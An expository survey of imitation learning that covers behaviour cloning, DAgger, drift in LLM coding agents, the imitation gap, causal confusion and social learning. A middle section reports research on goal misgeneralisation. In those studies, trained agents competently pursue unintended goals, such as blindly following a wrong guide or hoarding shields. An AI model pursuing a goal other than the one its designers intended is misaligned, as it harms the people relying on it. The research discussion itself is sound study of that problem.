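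In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never included getting over one from right beside it. The policy trained with DAgger eventually learned to get unstuck. It travelled about 2,980 units per stage, out of 4,200 to 4,300, and 3,030 when the planner controlled some of the steps in the early rounds.

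DAgger helped less in a handwriting task, where the learner read a word letter by letter and used each guess to help with the next. A policy trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6% of letters right, and DAgger got 85.5%. The previous guess is only a small part of the input, so a wrong one doesn't take the learner far from the inputs it was trained on.

### How many recordings are enough

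The εH² bound assumes a given error rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead studied how many recorded episodes a clone needs. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, they found that this number can grow much more slowly with the length of the task than researchers had thought.

Two clones with the same 1% error rate over 100-step episodes can lose very different amounts of reward. A clone that is wrong at every step of one episode in a hundred, and nowhere else, loses at most 1% of the total reward. A clone that makes one mistake in every episode could lose all of it, but it would also deviate from every recorded episode, so training should reject it. A clone that matches several thousand whole episodes is unlikely to go wrong in more than a small share of new ones, however long they are.

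Foster and colleagues prove a precise version of this for an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. Let ρ be the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during an episode. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states, so ρ is the same whichever of them is acting. Distribution shift begins only after the first disagreement and therefore can't increase ρ. If R is the highest total reward an episode can give, the clone's average reward is at most Rρ below the expert's.

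The clone has to train with the log loss, the sum of −log π(a|s) over the recorded steps. Adding these terms over an episode gives minus the logarithm of the probability that the clone would take all of the expert's actions in order, so the loss measures how well the clone fits whole episodes. After n recorded episodes, the clone's expected loss of reward compared with the expert is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

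8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. With a million policies and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 140R/n. About 14,000 recorded episodes would then guarantee a loss of at most 1% of R, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals H, and the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

This doesn't contradict the older bound. A clone that still makes a mistake in most episodes after training can lose as much as Ross and Bagnell said. The new result gives conditions under which recordings alone will remove such mistakes, and they are demanding:

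- The learner's set of policies must include the expert's own policy. If it contains only approximations that differ from the expert at a small share of steps, the extra factor of H can return.
- The expert must be deterministic. If it sometimes varies its action in the same state, the loss can shrink in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. In the worst case, the number needed grows with H² again.
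- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. A learner with a separate policy for each step has H things to learn, which also brings back the extra factor.

Under these conditions, asking the expert for corrections during training brings no general improvement. Foster and colleagues prove that every method, with or without corrections, has an expected loss of order H/n on some problems, even when recovering from any mistake adds little loss. But corrections can help greatly in some cases. In one two-step example, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a wrong first action is easy to learn to correct. A learner with only recordings has to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction.

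Foster and colleagues also tested the theory in simulation, scaling total rewards so that they did not depend on episode length. In a walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, they varied episodes from 50 to 500 steps and found that the clone's loss hardly depended on length. In BeamRider it fell slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples. In a task where a language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, the loss rose with length, but longer series also needed a more complicated policy.

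The experts in all these tests were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so the policies it could learn were certain to include the expert's. In the kart experiment, though, a weighted sum of pixel colours probably can't reproduce how a person steers, and people don't steer in exactly the same way every time they see the same picture. This may be why extra laps helped the cloned driver so little.

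### Measured drift in coding agents

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in language models that fix software bugs. Such an agent reads files, runs tests and edits code over up to 80 turns, and its input for each action includes everything it has written and seen so far. Smaller "student" models learned by imitating successful runs of a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the expert was again a program.

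To measure how far the students strayed from the expert, Lauffer and colleagues ran each model 50 times on ten problems. They used a separate language model to convert the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, then calculated the distance between the student's and the expert's distributions of these lists. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30 and kept rising after that. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close together throughout, so chance variation doesn't explain the trend. But the history includes the student's own wording and reasoning, so some of the distance may reflect a different style rather than a worse position.

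Lauffer and colleagues adapted DAgger to bring the expert into these situations. The student starts fixing a bug, and the expert takes over at a randomly chosen turn among the first 30 and finishes the job. The expert isn't told that another model took the earlier turns. In one example, the student failed to find the faulty code in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, wrote a repair and tested it. The researchers call such runs on-policy expert corrections because the student's own policy produced the situation the expert takes over. They kept only runs whose repair passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns.

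This expert takes control and continues to the end, whereas DAgger's expert labels each state with the action it would take while the learner stays in control. The outcome then shows whether the expert's corrections worked, but DAgger's mathematical guarantee no longer holds.

The corrections improved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 36.0% of the bugs after training on 3,000 complete expert runs, and 40.0% after training on nearly the same amount of data, made up of 2,000 complete runs and 961 corrections. With about 2,000 examples in all, replacing half the complete runs with corrections raised the score from 34.4% to 39.0%, a relative gain of 13%. Students with 7 billion parameters gained 14%, learning from a 32-billion-parameter expert that had learned from Claude's runs.

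The larger student did best when trained on a mixture of corrections, which showed it how to recover from a poor start, and complete runs, which showed it how to start well. Corrections that began at turns 16 to 30 were slightly more useful than those that began at turns 0 to 6 (32.6% against 31.0%), as one would expect if the student needs most help where it has drifted furthest. However, the difference is only about eight bugs, so this is weak evidence.

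The expert's part of each run was essential. When the larger student also trained on its own turns before the handover, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, barely above its starting score of 31.2%. Training only on its own successful runs made it considerably worse. Some of these runs had succeeded despite long repetition, and the researchers had to filter out those in which the student took the same action three times in a row or read files twenty times in a row.

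The student still got stuck after training on corrections. Lauffer and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, classify the failed runs. About 18% of failures ended without a proposed repair, whether or not the training data included corrections, and in roughly half of those the student was stuck in a loop. Corrections seem to have helped mainly by improving the repairs the student proposed.

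These agents don't meet the conditions that Foster and colleagues set out, because the students were smaller than their experts and may have been unable to represent the experts' policies. The agents' drift is therefore compatible with the theory.

### Preparing for mistakes when the expert can't return

An expert who can't be present later may be able to demonstrate in advance how to recover from difficulties. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) describes earlier work in which human operators deliberately got into difficulties and recorded how they got out. These recordings give the learner examples of recovery, but making them takes a lot of the expert's time, and nobody can rehearse every possible difficulty.

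Yoon and Seo instead add recordings from novices and mediocre performers, which are easy to collect and cover far more situations. A second network, called a discriminator, estimates the probability d that a recorded action came from the expert, and the learner weights each example by d/(1 − d). An action equally likely to have come from either source gets a weight of 1, while one with d = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25. The learner can then learn sensible actions for situations the expert never encountered.

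Once in use, the robot treats its own experience as another set of imperfect demonstrations. When it detects a distribution shift, it scores its recent actions with the discriminator and trains further on them, weighted by those scores. Yoon and Seo report that this outperformed earlier methods on simulated robots when they added noise to the surroundings. But the discriminator scores an action by its resemblance to the expert's. The scores may therefore be least reliable in states unlike any the expert visited, which is where the robot most needs them.

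Sometimes the recordings misrepresent even the expert's ordinary behaviour. If cameras in different rooms record at different rates, a robot trained to copy the expert learns too much from some rooms and too little from others. Seo, Lee and colleagues, in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, train the robot for the worst mix of states that a policy could produce within a set distance of the data. The robot then can't do well in the frequently recorded rooms at the expense of the others. This method reweights the recorded states, but it can't supply the right action for a state that was never recorded.

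### When the expert knew more than the learner

All of these remedies assume that the learner could work out the right action from what it observes. Suppose instead that an agent must choose one of three doors. One of the first two gives a reward of +2 and the other gives −4, with each equally likely to be the good one. The third door always gives +1. The expert can see which door gives +2, but the learner can't.

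A learner that follows the expert live goes through the same door and earns 2. Recordings of the expert show it choosing each of the first two doors half the time and never the third. To the learner, all these recordings start from the same state. The log loss is lowest if it assigns a probability of ½ to each of the first two doors and 0 to the third, so the clone earns

½ × 2 + ½ × (−4) = −1

on average. The best policy without the expert's knowledge is to take the third door every time and earn 1. The clone reproduces the expert's choices in exactly the right proportions, yet it would do better by never doing what the expert did.

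More recordings would only make the clone's estimate of the proportions more precise. DAgger doesn't help either, because an expert who looks at the learner's position will always name whichever door gives +2, and the learner still won't be able to observe the reason for the choice. The theory by Foster and colleagues doesn't apply, since it requires an expert whose policy the learner could follow using its own observations.

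The difficulty remains if the learner has a hint. If it chooses the good one of the two risky doors with probability q, it earns 2q − 4(1 − q) = 6q − 4 on average, which beats the safe door only if q is above 5/6. Always following a hint that is right 90% of the time would earn 1.4. But a clone that copies the expert's proportions would follow the hint only 90% of the time. It would then find the good door with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% and earn 0.92 on average, slightly less than the safe door's 1.

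In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), Weihs and colleagues call this kind of problem the imitation gap. They propose it as one explanation for why imitating a more capable teacher can produce a worse policy, a result that had puzzled researchers. In navigation, for example, a program with a complete map goes straight to a hidden object, so its recordings contain no searching, the skill that a learner without a map needs most.

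Their remedy, ADVISOR, combines imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusts the weight of each during training. Suppose a long corridor leads to the three doors. The learner can easily predict the expert's steps along the corridor, so imitation is a quick way to learn them. It can't predict the expert's choice of door, so it should learn that part from the reward, which would soon lead it to the safe door. However, the learner now needs a reward signal and a chance to practise, and one of the main attractions of cloning is that it requires neither.

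Weihs and colleagues tested ADVISOR on thirteen tasks, using more than six billion training steps in the faster simulators. Most tasks involved navigation, where a program can quickly compute the shortest path and serve as the expert. Weihs and colleagues say the method still needs testing in other areas, such as interactive robotics and natural language.

Another way to avoid the gap is to record an expert that sees only what the learner will see. Goal Cycle's experts had to find the order themselves, so recordings of them would show how to search. Recordings of GoalCycle3D's bots would show only correct circuits, because the bots had the order in advance.

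### Mistaking a by-product for a reason

If the door game lasts ten rounds and the same door stays good throughout, an agent can learn from its first result. Each recording now shows the expert opening one of the two risky doors ten times in a row. A clone that remembers its last action could fit the recordings perfectly by choosing a risky door at random in the first round and then repeating its choice. It would earn 20 half the time and lose 40 the other half, for an average of −10.

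A better policy would change doors after a loss. But the expert never lost, so the recordings fit this policy and plain repetition equally well. With DAgger, the expert would see the learner at the doors after a loss and name the other door. The learner would soon learn to switch after losing. It would then average −1 in the first round and earn 2 in each of the other nine.

| | One round | Ten rounds, same good door |
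|---|---|---|
| Following the expert live | 2 | 20 |
| Clone that repeats its first choice | −1 | −10 |
| Learner trained with DAgger | −1 | 17 |
| Best policy without the expert's knowledge | 1 | 17 |

In a single round, the expert's corrections are useless because they depend on something the learner can't observe. Over ten rounds, they also depend on the learner's own losses, which it can observe. The learner still takes the initial gamble, which is worthwhile only if there are more than three rounds.

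The expert's choices resulted from its knowledge of the good door, so its previous choice did not cause its next one. The clone still bases each choice on the previous one, which is its own guess once it is deployed. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine call this error causal misidentification, in which a policy relies on something that accompanied the expert's actions in the recordings but didn't cause them.

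The error can occur even if the learner sees everything the expert saw. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 20 seconds and then drives for another 20, while a camera records five frames a second. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong in only one of these 200 frames (0.5%), the one in which the driver releases the brake. On the road, that one error keeps the car stopped at the light for the rest of the journey, much as in the worst case behind the εH² bound.

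More recordings of the same kind would not expose the mistake, because the previous action predicts the next one in all of them. Removing the previous action from the input would solve the problem at the traffic light, but many tasks require memory. In the ten-round door game, an agent can learn from a loss only if it remembers which door it opened.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) summarises the remedy by de Haan and colleagues in three steps. The learner first separates its observations into distinct features, then learns how to act under every hypothesis about which features matter, and finally tries its policies in the environment to find the right hypothesis. The number of hypotheses doubles with each added feature, so ten features allow 1,024, but a well-chosen trial can rule out many at once. For example, if a car stays stopped at a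 green light, every hypothesis that makes it do so must be wrong.

De Haan and colleagues found evidence of the problem in natural imitation tasks, but had so far tested their solution only in simpler environments with a deliberately added misleading signal. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* concentrates on the most common misleading signal, the previous action, and so avoids searching through all the possible causes. It trains the learner to discard information about the previous action that isn't needed to predict the next one. The method works from recordings alone, in settings where the learner can't see everything and so has to use past observations.

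Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, also need no further help from the expert, but they need control over how an episode starts. Because the experimenter sets the starting state, the expert's earlier actions can't have influenced it, which makes it easier to tell a cause of the expert's behaviour from a by-product. Their algorithm then hides misleading features from the learner. Under certain assumptions, it never hides a feature that influenced the expert, though it may leave some misleading ones in place. They demonstrated it on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a jointed arm.

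DAgger can also break these false connections. If the cloned car sits at a green light for 100 frames, the expert adds 100 examples in which the previous action was to brake and the right action is to drive. The learner in Super Mario Bros. may have formed a similar false connection, since its input included its last six actions. Ross and colleagues attribute Mario getting stuck to a lack of examples close to an obstacle, but a habit of repeating recent actions could also have kept him there. Examples of the planner getting Mario unstuck would have helped with both problems.

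## Following an expert who is wrong

In the cases so far, the agent has usually had an expert worth copying, even if the expert later vanished or knew things the agent could not observe. When the expert is wrong, following it and remembering what it did hurt the agent, and an agent that is better at both can lose more. The agent then has to use its own results to judge the expert.

### The anti-expert test

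In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the trained MEDAL-ADR agent, which had learned to follow an expert bot and remember its route. They paired it with an "anti-expert", a program that always chooses a next sphere that is wrong according to the hidden order. The tests used five spheres in worlds 32 metres on a side, with obstacles, and the partner stayed visible throughout. The agent ran 100 times with each of three partners: the expert bot, the anti-expert and a bot that behaved randomly.

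The agent followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next and scored far worse than a random policy. In an episode with time for 20 sphere entries, such an agent gets +1 for the first and −1 for each of the other 19, for a total of −18. According to Shah and colleagues, doing nothing or acting randomly would usually earn 0 or 1. The agent did so badly because it was still good at walking around obstacles and keeping up with its partner.

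The agent also had the information it needed to detect the problem, since its network receives the latest reward as an input. Shah and colleagues would have liked the agent to follow the anti-expert at first, register the penalty at the first wrong sphere, and then start looking for the right order itself.

A bad guide can even make that search quick. Five spheres allow twelve circuits. Suppose the correct one is A, B, C, D, E, and the anti-expert visits A, C, E and then B. The penalty at C shows that A and C aren't neighbours, which rules out six of the twelve circuits. The penalty at E rules out another four, and the penalty at B leaves only the correct circuit. An agent that followed the anti-expert this far and then used what it had learned would finish its 20 entries with 1 − 3 + 16 = 14 points.

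### Wrong routes and unsteady movement

DeepMind's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* shows an episode in which the bot demonstrates an incorrect route for the first half and then disappears. The MEDAL-ADR agent continues along the incorrect route by itself, just as it would have with a correct one.

In another episode, the bot shows a correct route for 900 steps and then switches to an incorrect one. The agent follows it there too, despite having collected rewards in the correct order for half the episode. In a companion episode, the bot vanishes at that point instead, and the agent continues along the correct route. These are single episodes, so they show that the agent can behave this way but not how often it does.

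The team also tested how the agent coped with a bot that moved erratically, which it had never encountered in training. The bot led it around five spheres in flat, empty worlds for 900 steps and then left. The agent could learn and recall the route when the noise in the bot's movements was no more than 30%. With 50% noise, it still succeeded by following while the bot was present. Above 50%, the bot's behaviour was too disordered to be useful.

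This tolerance is useful because people don't move like scripted bots. But it doesn't show that the agent can judge whether a guide is right. The noise disturbed the bot's movements without changing the order it was meant to demonstrate, so the agent was still right to keep following. An agent that always follows its guide would tolerate this noise, but it would also follow a steady guide who was wrong.

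### The argument for goal misgeneralisation

Shah and colleagues classify the anti-expert result as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal even though its training feedback was correct. The reward was correct here, since it depended only on the agent's own visits to spheres. Their case can be set out as follows:

1. In training, an agent that reproduced its partner's route and an agent that sought the right order would both have done well.
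2. In the test, the agent is capable of visiting the spheres in the right order.
3. Its behaviour in the test doesn't fit the goal of visiting them in the right order.
4. Its behaviour does fit the goal of reproducing its partner's route.

"Goal" has a behavioural meaning in this argument. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the system as performing the corresponding task well. The network doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want anything.

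The last two premises are easy to accept, because the scores rule out the intended goal and the agent's path closely follows its partner's. The episode in which the agent repeats a wrong route alone also helps to identify the unintended goal. An agent whose only goal was to be near its partner would have no reason to keep following the route after the partner had gone.

The claim about training is only approximately true, because experimenting would have earned extra points whenever the bot vanished before completing a circuit. Such moments evidently weren't common or rewarding enough to lead MEDAL-ADR to experiment.

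Another of Shah and colleagues' examples shows that an unintended goal can persist despite some contrary evidence. In a small grid world, an agent earns +1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. A shielded agent destroys the monster but uses up the shield. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In training, the agent was rewarded for the apples it ate and never for a shield. In test episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, didn't have this problem.

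### Was the agent capable of the task?

The weakest premise is that MEDAL-ADR was capable of finding the right order. If it wasn't, its failure was at least partly a lack of skill. Shah and colleagues illustrate that kind of failure by turning the agent's observations upside down. The agent then gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent.

MEDAL-ADR could not solve the task alone. With an anti-expert, it still has to work out the order from its own rewards, although the anti-expert leads it to the spheres. In their summary of this example, Shah and colleagues list moving through the environment and imitating another agent as the agent's capabilities, but not finding an order by trial and error.

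However, Shah and colleagues use a broad definition of capability, which they call provisional. They count a system as capable of a task if it needs only a little further tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Agents in the simple four-sphere game began experimenting with orders once they could follow and remember, so MEDAL-ADR may have been close to having that skill. But nobody has reported tuning it on the five-sphere game with obstacles, so we don't know how quickly it would learn.

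The episode in which the bot goes wrong halfway makes a better case. The agent had already walked the correct route and been rewarded for it, so it didn't need to discover anything. It could also continue without help, as it did when the bot disappeared. It only had to follow the route it remembered instead of the bot's new one. Its failure is therefore hard to explain as a lack of skill, though establishing this would take many such episodes, with the same worlds and orders in both conditions.

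How much it matters whether the agent could have found the order depends on the definition of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues mention an earlier one by Di Langosco and colleagues, under which a policy's goal misgeneralises if the policy acts in a goal-directed way but doesn't achieve high reward. The anti-expert result meets that definition either way. The distinction still matters in practice, because an agent that can find the order needs only to learn when to stop following the expert, while one that can't must also learn what to do instead.

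### Trusting a guide who was never wrong

Following the wrong expert was arguably reasonable. The agent had trained only with near-perfect experts, for the equivalent of more than 650,000 episodes, and *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* calls the result unsurprising for this reason. On this view, the agent learned to follow experts because they were reliable in training, and the experimenters then tested it with one that was not.

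This is a good reason to follow the anti-expert to the first wrong sphere, but a much weaker reason to follow it to the tenth. Suppose one guide in a thousand is bad, so the odds that this one is bad start at 1 to 999. Suppose also that 5% of the agent's sphere entries bring a penalty when it follows a good guide, because it sometimes enters a wrong sphere by mistake, and that 90% do when it follows a bad one. A penalty is then 18 times likelier if the guide is bad, so by Bayes' rule each penalty multiplies the odds by 18.

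| Penalties in a row | Odds that the guide is wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 18 to 999 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 324 to 999 | 24% |
| 3 | 5,832 to 999 | 85% |
| 4 | 104,976 to 999 | 99% |

The next entry is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points on average with a good guide and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 with a bad one. Following the guide therefore gains points on average as long as the probability that the guide is bad stays below 0.9/1.7, or about 53%. An agent that reasoned this way would keep following after two penalties and stop after three.

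A much longer record of good guides would make little difference. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened in n cases, gives about 1/(n + 2). After 650,000 good guides, the chance that the next one is wrong would be roughly 1 in 650,000. Five penalties in a row would multiply the odds that the guide is wrong by 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, which would still raise the probability to about 74%.

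The numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that each penalty is separate evidence. If the agent has lost its place in the order, one slip could cause several penalties, which should then count for less. Even so, a guide would need an extraordinary record to outweigh a whole episode of penalties. MEDAL-ADR behaved as if its prior were exactly zero, which is the only prior that could never change, because zero multiplied by 18 any number of times is still zero.

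The network probably had no estimate of the guide's reliability to revise. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever responses to a penalty bring more reward. The bot's route was always right in training, so a penalty meant that the agent had strayed from the route or misremembered it, and the best response was to follow the bot more closely. If MEDAL-ADR learned that response, it did use its penalties, but its response made matters worse when it was following an anti-expert. Nobody has tested this explanation, but an experimenter could check whether the agent moves closer to its partner after a penalty.

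### Training with experts who make mistakes

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* proposes training the agent with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from its own. The hoped-for result is selective social learning, in which the agent follows others only when the evidence suggests they are worth following and otherwise explores for itself.

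Shah and colleagues tested the effect of adding variety to training levels in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player must reach a coin, normally at the far right of the level. An agent trained on normal levels learned to run to the right-hand end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. Its score was almost the same when the coin was invisible. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to go for the coin wherever it was.

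Even modest variety can therefore be enough, provided it is in the right feature. MEDAL-ADR's bots already differed in speed and in how often they disappeared, but neither difference indicated that their route might be wrong. As Shah and colleagues point out, designers would have to anticipate every feature that might matter, and many features never change during training.

Bad guides also have to be common enough to affect the reward. In the 20-entry example, an agent that follows an anti-expert throughout scores −18, and one that changes course after three penalties scores 14. If a fraction q of the guides are anti-experts, learning to change course raises the average score by 32q points per episode. That is 3.2 points if one guide in ten is bad, but only 0.03 if one in a thousand is, and ordinary variation between episodes could easily hide a difference that small. But if most guides are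 bad, the agent may never learn to follow them.

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents with unreliable experts and found this kind of trade-off. They wanted each generation of agents to learn from the previous one and then improve on it, as people do. Such an agent has to follow others, manage without them by the end, and notice where they fall short.

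Each training episode consisted of several attempts at the same task alongside an "oracle", a program with access to the answer. The learner could see the oracle at every step of the first attempt. The probability of seeing it then fell by an equal amount with each attempt, reaching zero in the last. With four attempts, the probabilities were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The learner's weights changed only between episodes, so within an episode it had to rely on its memory.

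The researchers also made the oracle fallible by corrupting the information it received. Unlike the unsteady movements in GoalCycle3D, this noise makes the oracle head purposefully for the wrong target, so its demonstration contains a real mistake.

In Memory Sequence, the simplest task, an agent has to predict a sequence of up to 24 items built from three different digits. A correct prediction earns 1, and a wrong one loses 1 and ends the attempt. An agent with a perfect memory but no guide would get only about 3.3 digits into the sequence on the fourth attempt, because each mistake ends the attempt and rules out just one digit. An agent that watches a guide can learn much more.

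Cook and colleagues trained agents with oracles of different accuracy, then replaced the oracle with the best agent of the previous generation. Agents whose oracles had been too accurate did worse at building on earlier generations. Cook and colleagues attribute this to relying too much on the oracle, which held back the agents' own learning. Agents whose oracles were too random also did badly, because they had never learned to make use of others. When the oracles' accuracy was between these extremes, later generations outperformed the noisy oracles.

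The best level of oracle accuracy depended on the task. It was higher in Goal Sequence, a grid game derived from Goal Cycle, than in Memory Sequence, though still imperfect. Cook and colleagues suggest that following is harder to learn in Goal Sequence, because an agent that sees only the nine squares in front of it has to find its guide and keep up with it. Even these agents relied on their guides a little too much. Each generation's score tended to drop slightly in the last attempt or two, when guidance was rare or absent.

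The improvement over generations is evidence that the agents copied somewhat selectively. The guide repeats its final attempt, including any mistakes, so an agent that copied everything could never do better. Successors must have departed from the demonstration in at least some of the places where it was wrong. But these guides were mostly right, and Cook and colleagues didn't test their agents with one that was always wrong. Their results support the proposal to vary the experts, but they don't show that this would stop MEDAL-ADR from following an expert who is wrong.

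Choosing between guides is a further skill, and the software helped the agents with it. In Goal Sequence, it picked the best performer of each generation for the next generation to watch. In Memory Sequence, the agents could see the whole previous generation, but for learning within an episode the software listed its members in order of performance. An appendix by Cook and colleagues explains that an agent should ideally learn to weight each guide by its place in the list. An agent that relied on this order would give guides the wrong weights if someone shuffled the list. In nature, individuals have to pick up such differences from signs of prestige.

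### Judging guides of unknown skill

*Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* describes a learner that has no such list. It plays a bandit, a game in which each option pays out with its own unknown probability. The learner sees which options other players choose but not what they win. The other players may be experts or beginners, or may have different aims, and the learner has to work out which of them are useful to it.

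Its method starts from its own experience. From its past wins and losses, it calculates the probability that each option is the best, which gives it a policy π_own. It also keeps a running estimate π_i of how often player i chooses each option, with recent choices counting for more. The researchers derive their rule for comparing players from the concept of free energy in physics. In practice it selects the player with the highest value of

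Σ π_own(a) · π_i(a)^(1/c)

where the sum runs over all the options a and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The score is high for a player who chooses decisively and favours options that have also worked for the learner. The learner gives itself a score too, by using π_own in place of π_i, and relies on its own experience if no other player scores higher.

Suppose the learner's experience gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being the best. With c = ½, a player who chooses the first option 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time scores 0.49. A player who favours the third option just as strongly scores 0.08. The learner's own score is 0.24, so the learner would draw on the first player's choices but ignore the second player's.

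At the start, when the learner gives all three options an equal chance of being best, both players would score 0.27 and the learner only 0.11. It would therefore learn from either player after seeing enough of their choices. A confident but misguided player can still mislead it early on, but the learner's own rewards then correct the mistake. MEDAL-ADR never made this correction.

In simulations with ten options, the learner watched players who always chose the best option, the second-best or the worst, and others who chose at random. When no competent player was present, it quickly went back to learning alone, and having watched the others did little harm to its results. A rival method that makes optimistic assumptions about other players did poorly in that situation, but it tended to do better than the learner when a perfect player was present, unless the researchers adjusted the learner's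 settings.

In one test, one player gradually went from perfect to random choices over 1,000 rounds while another went from random to perfect, and the learner shifted its attention from the first to the second. In another test, it picked out the one perfect player from a group that also contained three who always chose the worst option and two who chose at random.

These results come from a much easier problem than the sphere game. A bandit has no walls, routes or hidden order, and the learner can try any option at any time. More importantly, the learner's designers gave it both the rule for judging others and a good method of learning alone, whereas MEDAL-ADR would have to acquire both through training. If it learned only to recognise a bad guide, it could avoid further penalties by standing still, but it would have no way to find the hidden order.

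### When everyone copies

A guide may also be wrong because it copied someone whose information was out of date. The anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled this problem across a whole population in *Does biology constrain culture* (1988). He was contributing to a debate about whether biology limits culture, but his model applies to any group whose members can either learn for themselves or copy others.

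In each generation, one behaviour suits the current environment. Individual learners always find it, but learning reduces their fitness. Copiers avoid this loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation. The environment changes between generations with probability u, and the old behaviour then stops working.

Let p be the share of copiers and x the probability that a copier ends up with the right behaviour. For that to happen, the environment must have stayed the same, and the individual it copied must have been right. That individual was a learner with probability 1 − p, and so certainly right, or another copier with probability p, and so right with probability x. If the share of copiers stays constant, this gives

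x = (1 − u)(1 − p + px)

and therefore

x = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

*Does Culture Evolve?* gives values for redrawing one of Rogers' graphs. Everyone starts with a fitness of 1, and the right behaviour adds 1. Individual learning subtracts 0.9, so a learner's fitness is always 1.1. The environment changes in 80% of generations. A copier's fitness is 1 + x, where x depends on how many others are copying.

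| Share of copiers | Fitness of a copier | Fitness of an individual learner | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 56% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Everyone | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The first copiers do better than the learners, because almost everyone they might copy has checked the environment recently. Copying therefore spreads. As it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and more of what they pick up is out of date. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) compares copiers to scroungers, who get information from others with little effort but risk getting the wrong information. In this example, copying stops spreading when copiers make up about 56% of the population. Both groups then have a fitness of 1.10, the same as if nobody had ever copied. This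 result is known as Rogers' paradox.

A slower rate of change doesn't help the population in the long run. If the environment changes in only 10% of generations, copying spreads until nearly 99% of the population copies. Average fitness is again 1.10, because the spread of copying cancels the benefit of a more stable environment.

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, found the same pattern in a simulation with less extreme numbers. The environment changed in 1% of steps, and an attempt at individual learning succeeded 63% of the time after allowing for its penalty. The population's level of adaptation settled at about 0.58 with individual learners alone, and at the same level when members could also copy each other without penalty. Adding an AI system that reflected the population's average knowledge, and that anyone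 could consult without penalty, did not change that level either.

The paradox depends on individuals copying blindly. Collins and colleagues describe an alternative from earlier research, "critical" social learning, in which individuals switch between copying and learning for themselves, depending on which they expect to be more useful. In a simple version, they copy first, check whether the behaviour works, and learn for themselves if it doesn't.

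Suppose everyone in the example with 80% change did this, and checking did not reduce fitness. Everyone would end each generation with the right behaviour, so in the next generation copying would succeed 20% of the time and add 1. The other 80% would learn individually and add a net 0.1. Average fitness would be 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.28, well above the 1.10 that either learners alone or a mixture with blind copiers can reach. Choosing the source carefully can also help. In simulations for *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), a population with several AI systems to learn from settled at 0.578, about the same as with individual learning alone, but did much better when its members used a procedure to choose between the sources.

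MEDAL-ADR copies but doesn't check, so a group of such agents would resemble the last row of the table, with each agent waiting for another to show it the order. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* suggests using trained agents as the experts for the next generation, because good scripted experts are rarely available in harder tasks. That would work only if some of the agents could find the order themselves. Cook and colleagues' agents had a reason to learn to do this, because they had nobody to copy in the last attempt of every training episode.

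## Asking for help when nobody may answer

An agent could decide for itself when to consult an expert, rather than follow whoever is in view. It would then work alone by default and defer only at the steps where it asks. Researchers often call an expert who answers such requests a mentor.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the agent's chance of error. Suppose a correct action earns 1, a wrong one loses c, and the agent is right with probability p. A question costs k, and the mentor's answer is always correct. Asking is then better than acting alone if

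(1 − p)(1 + c) > k

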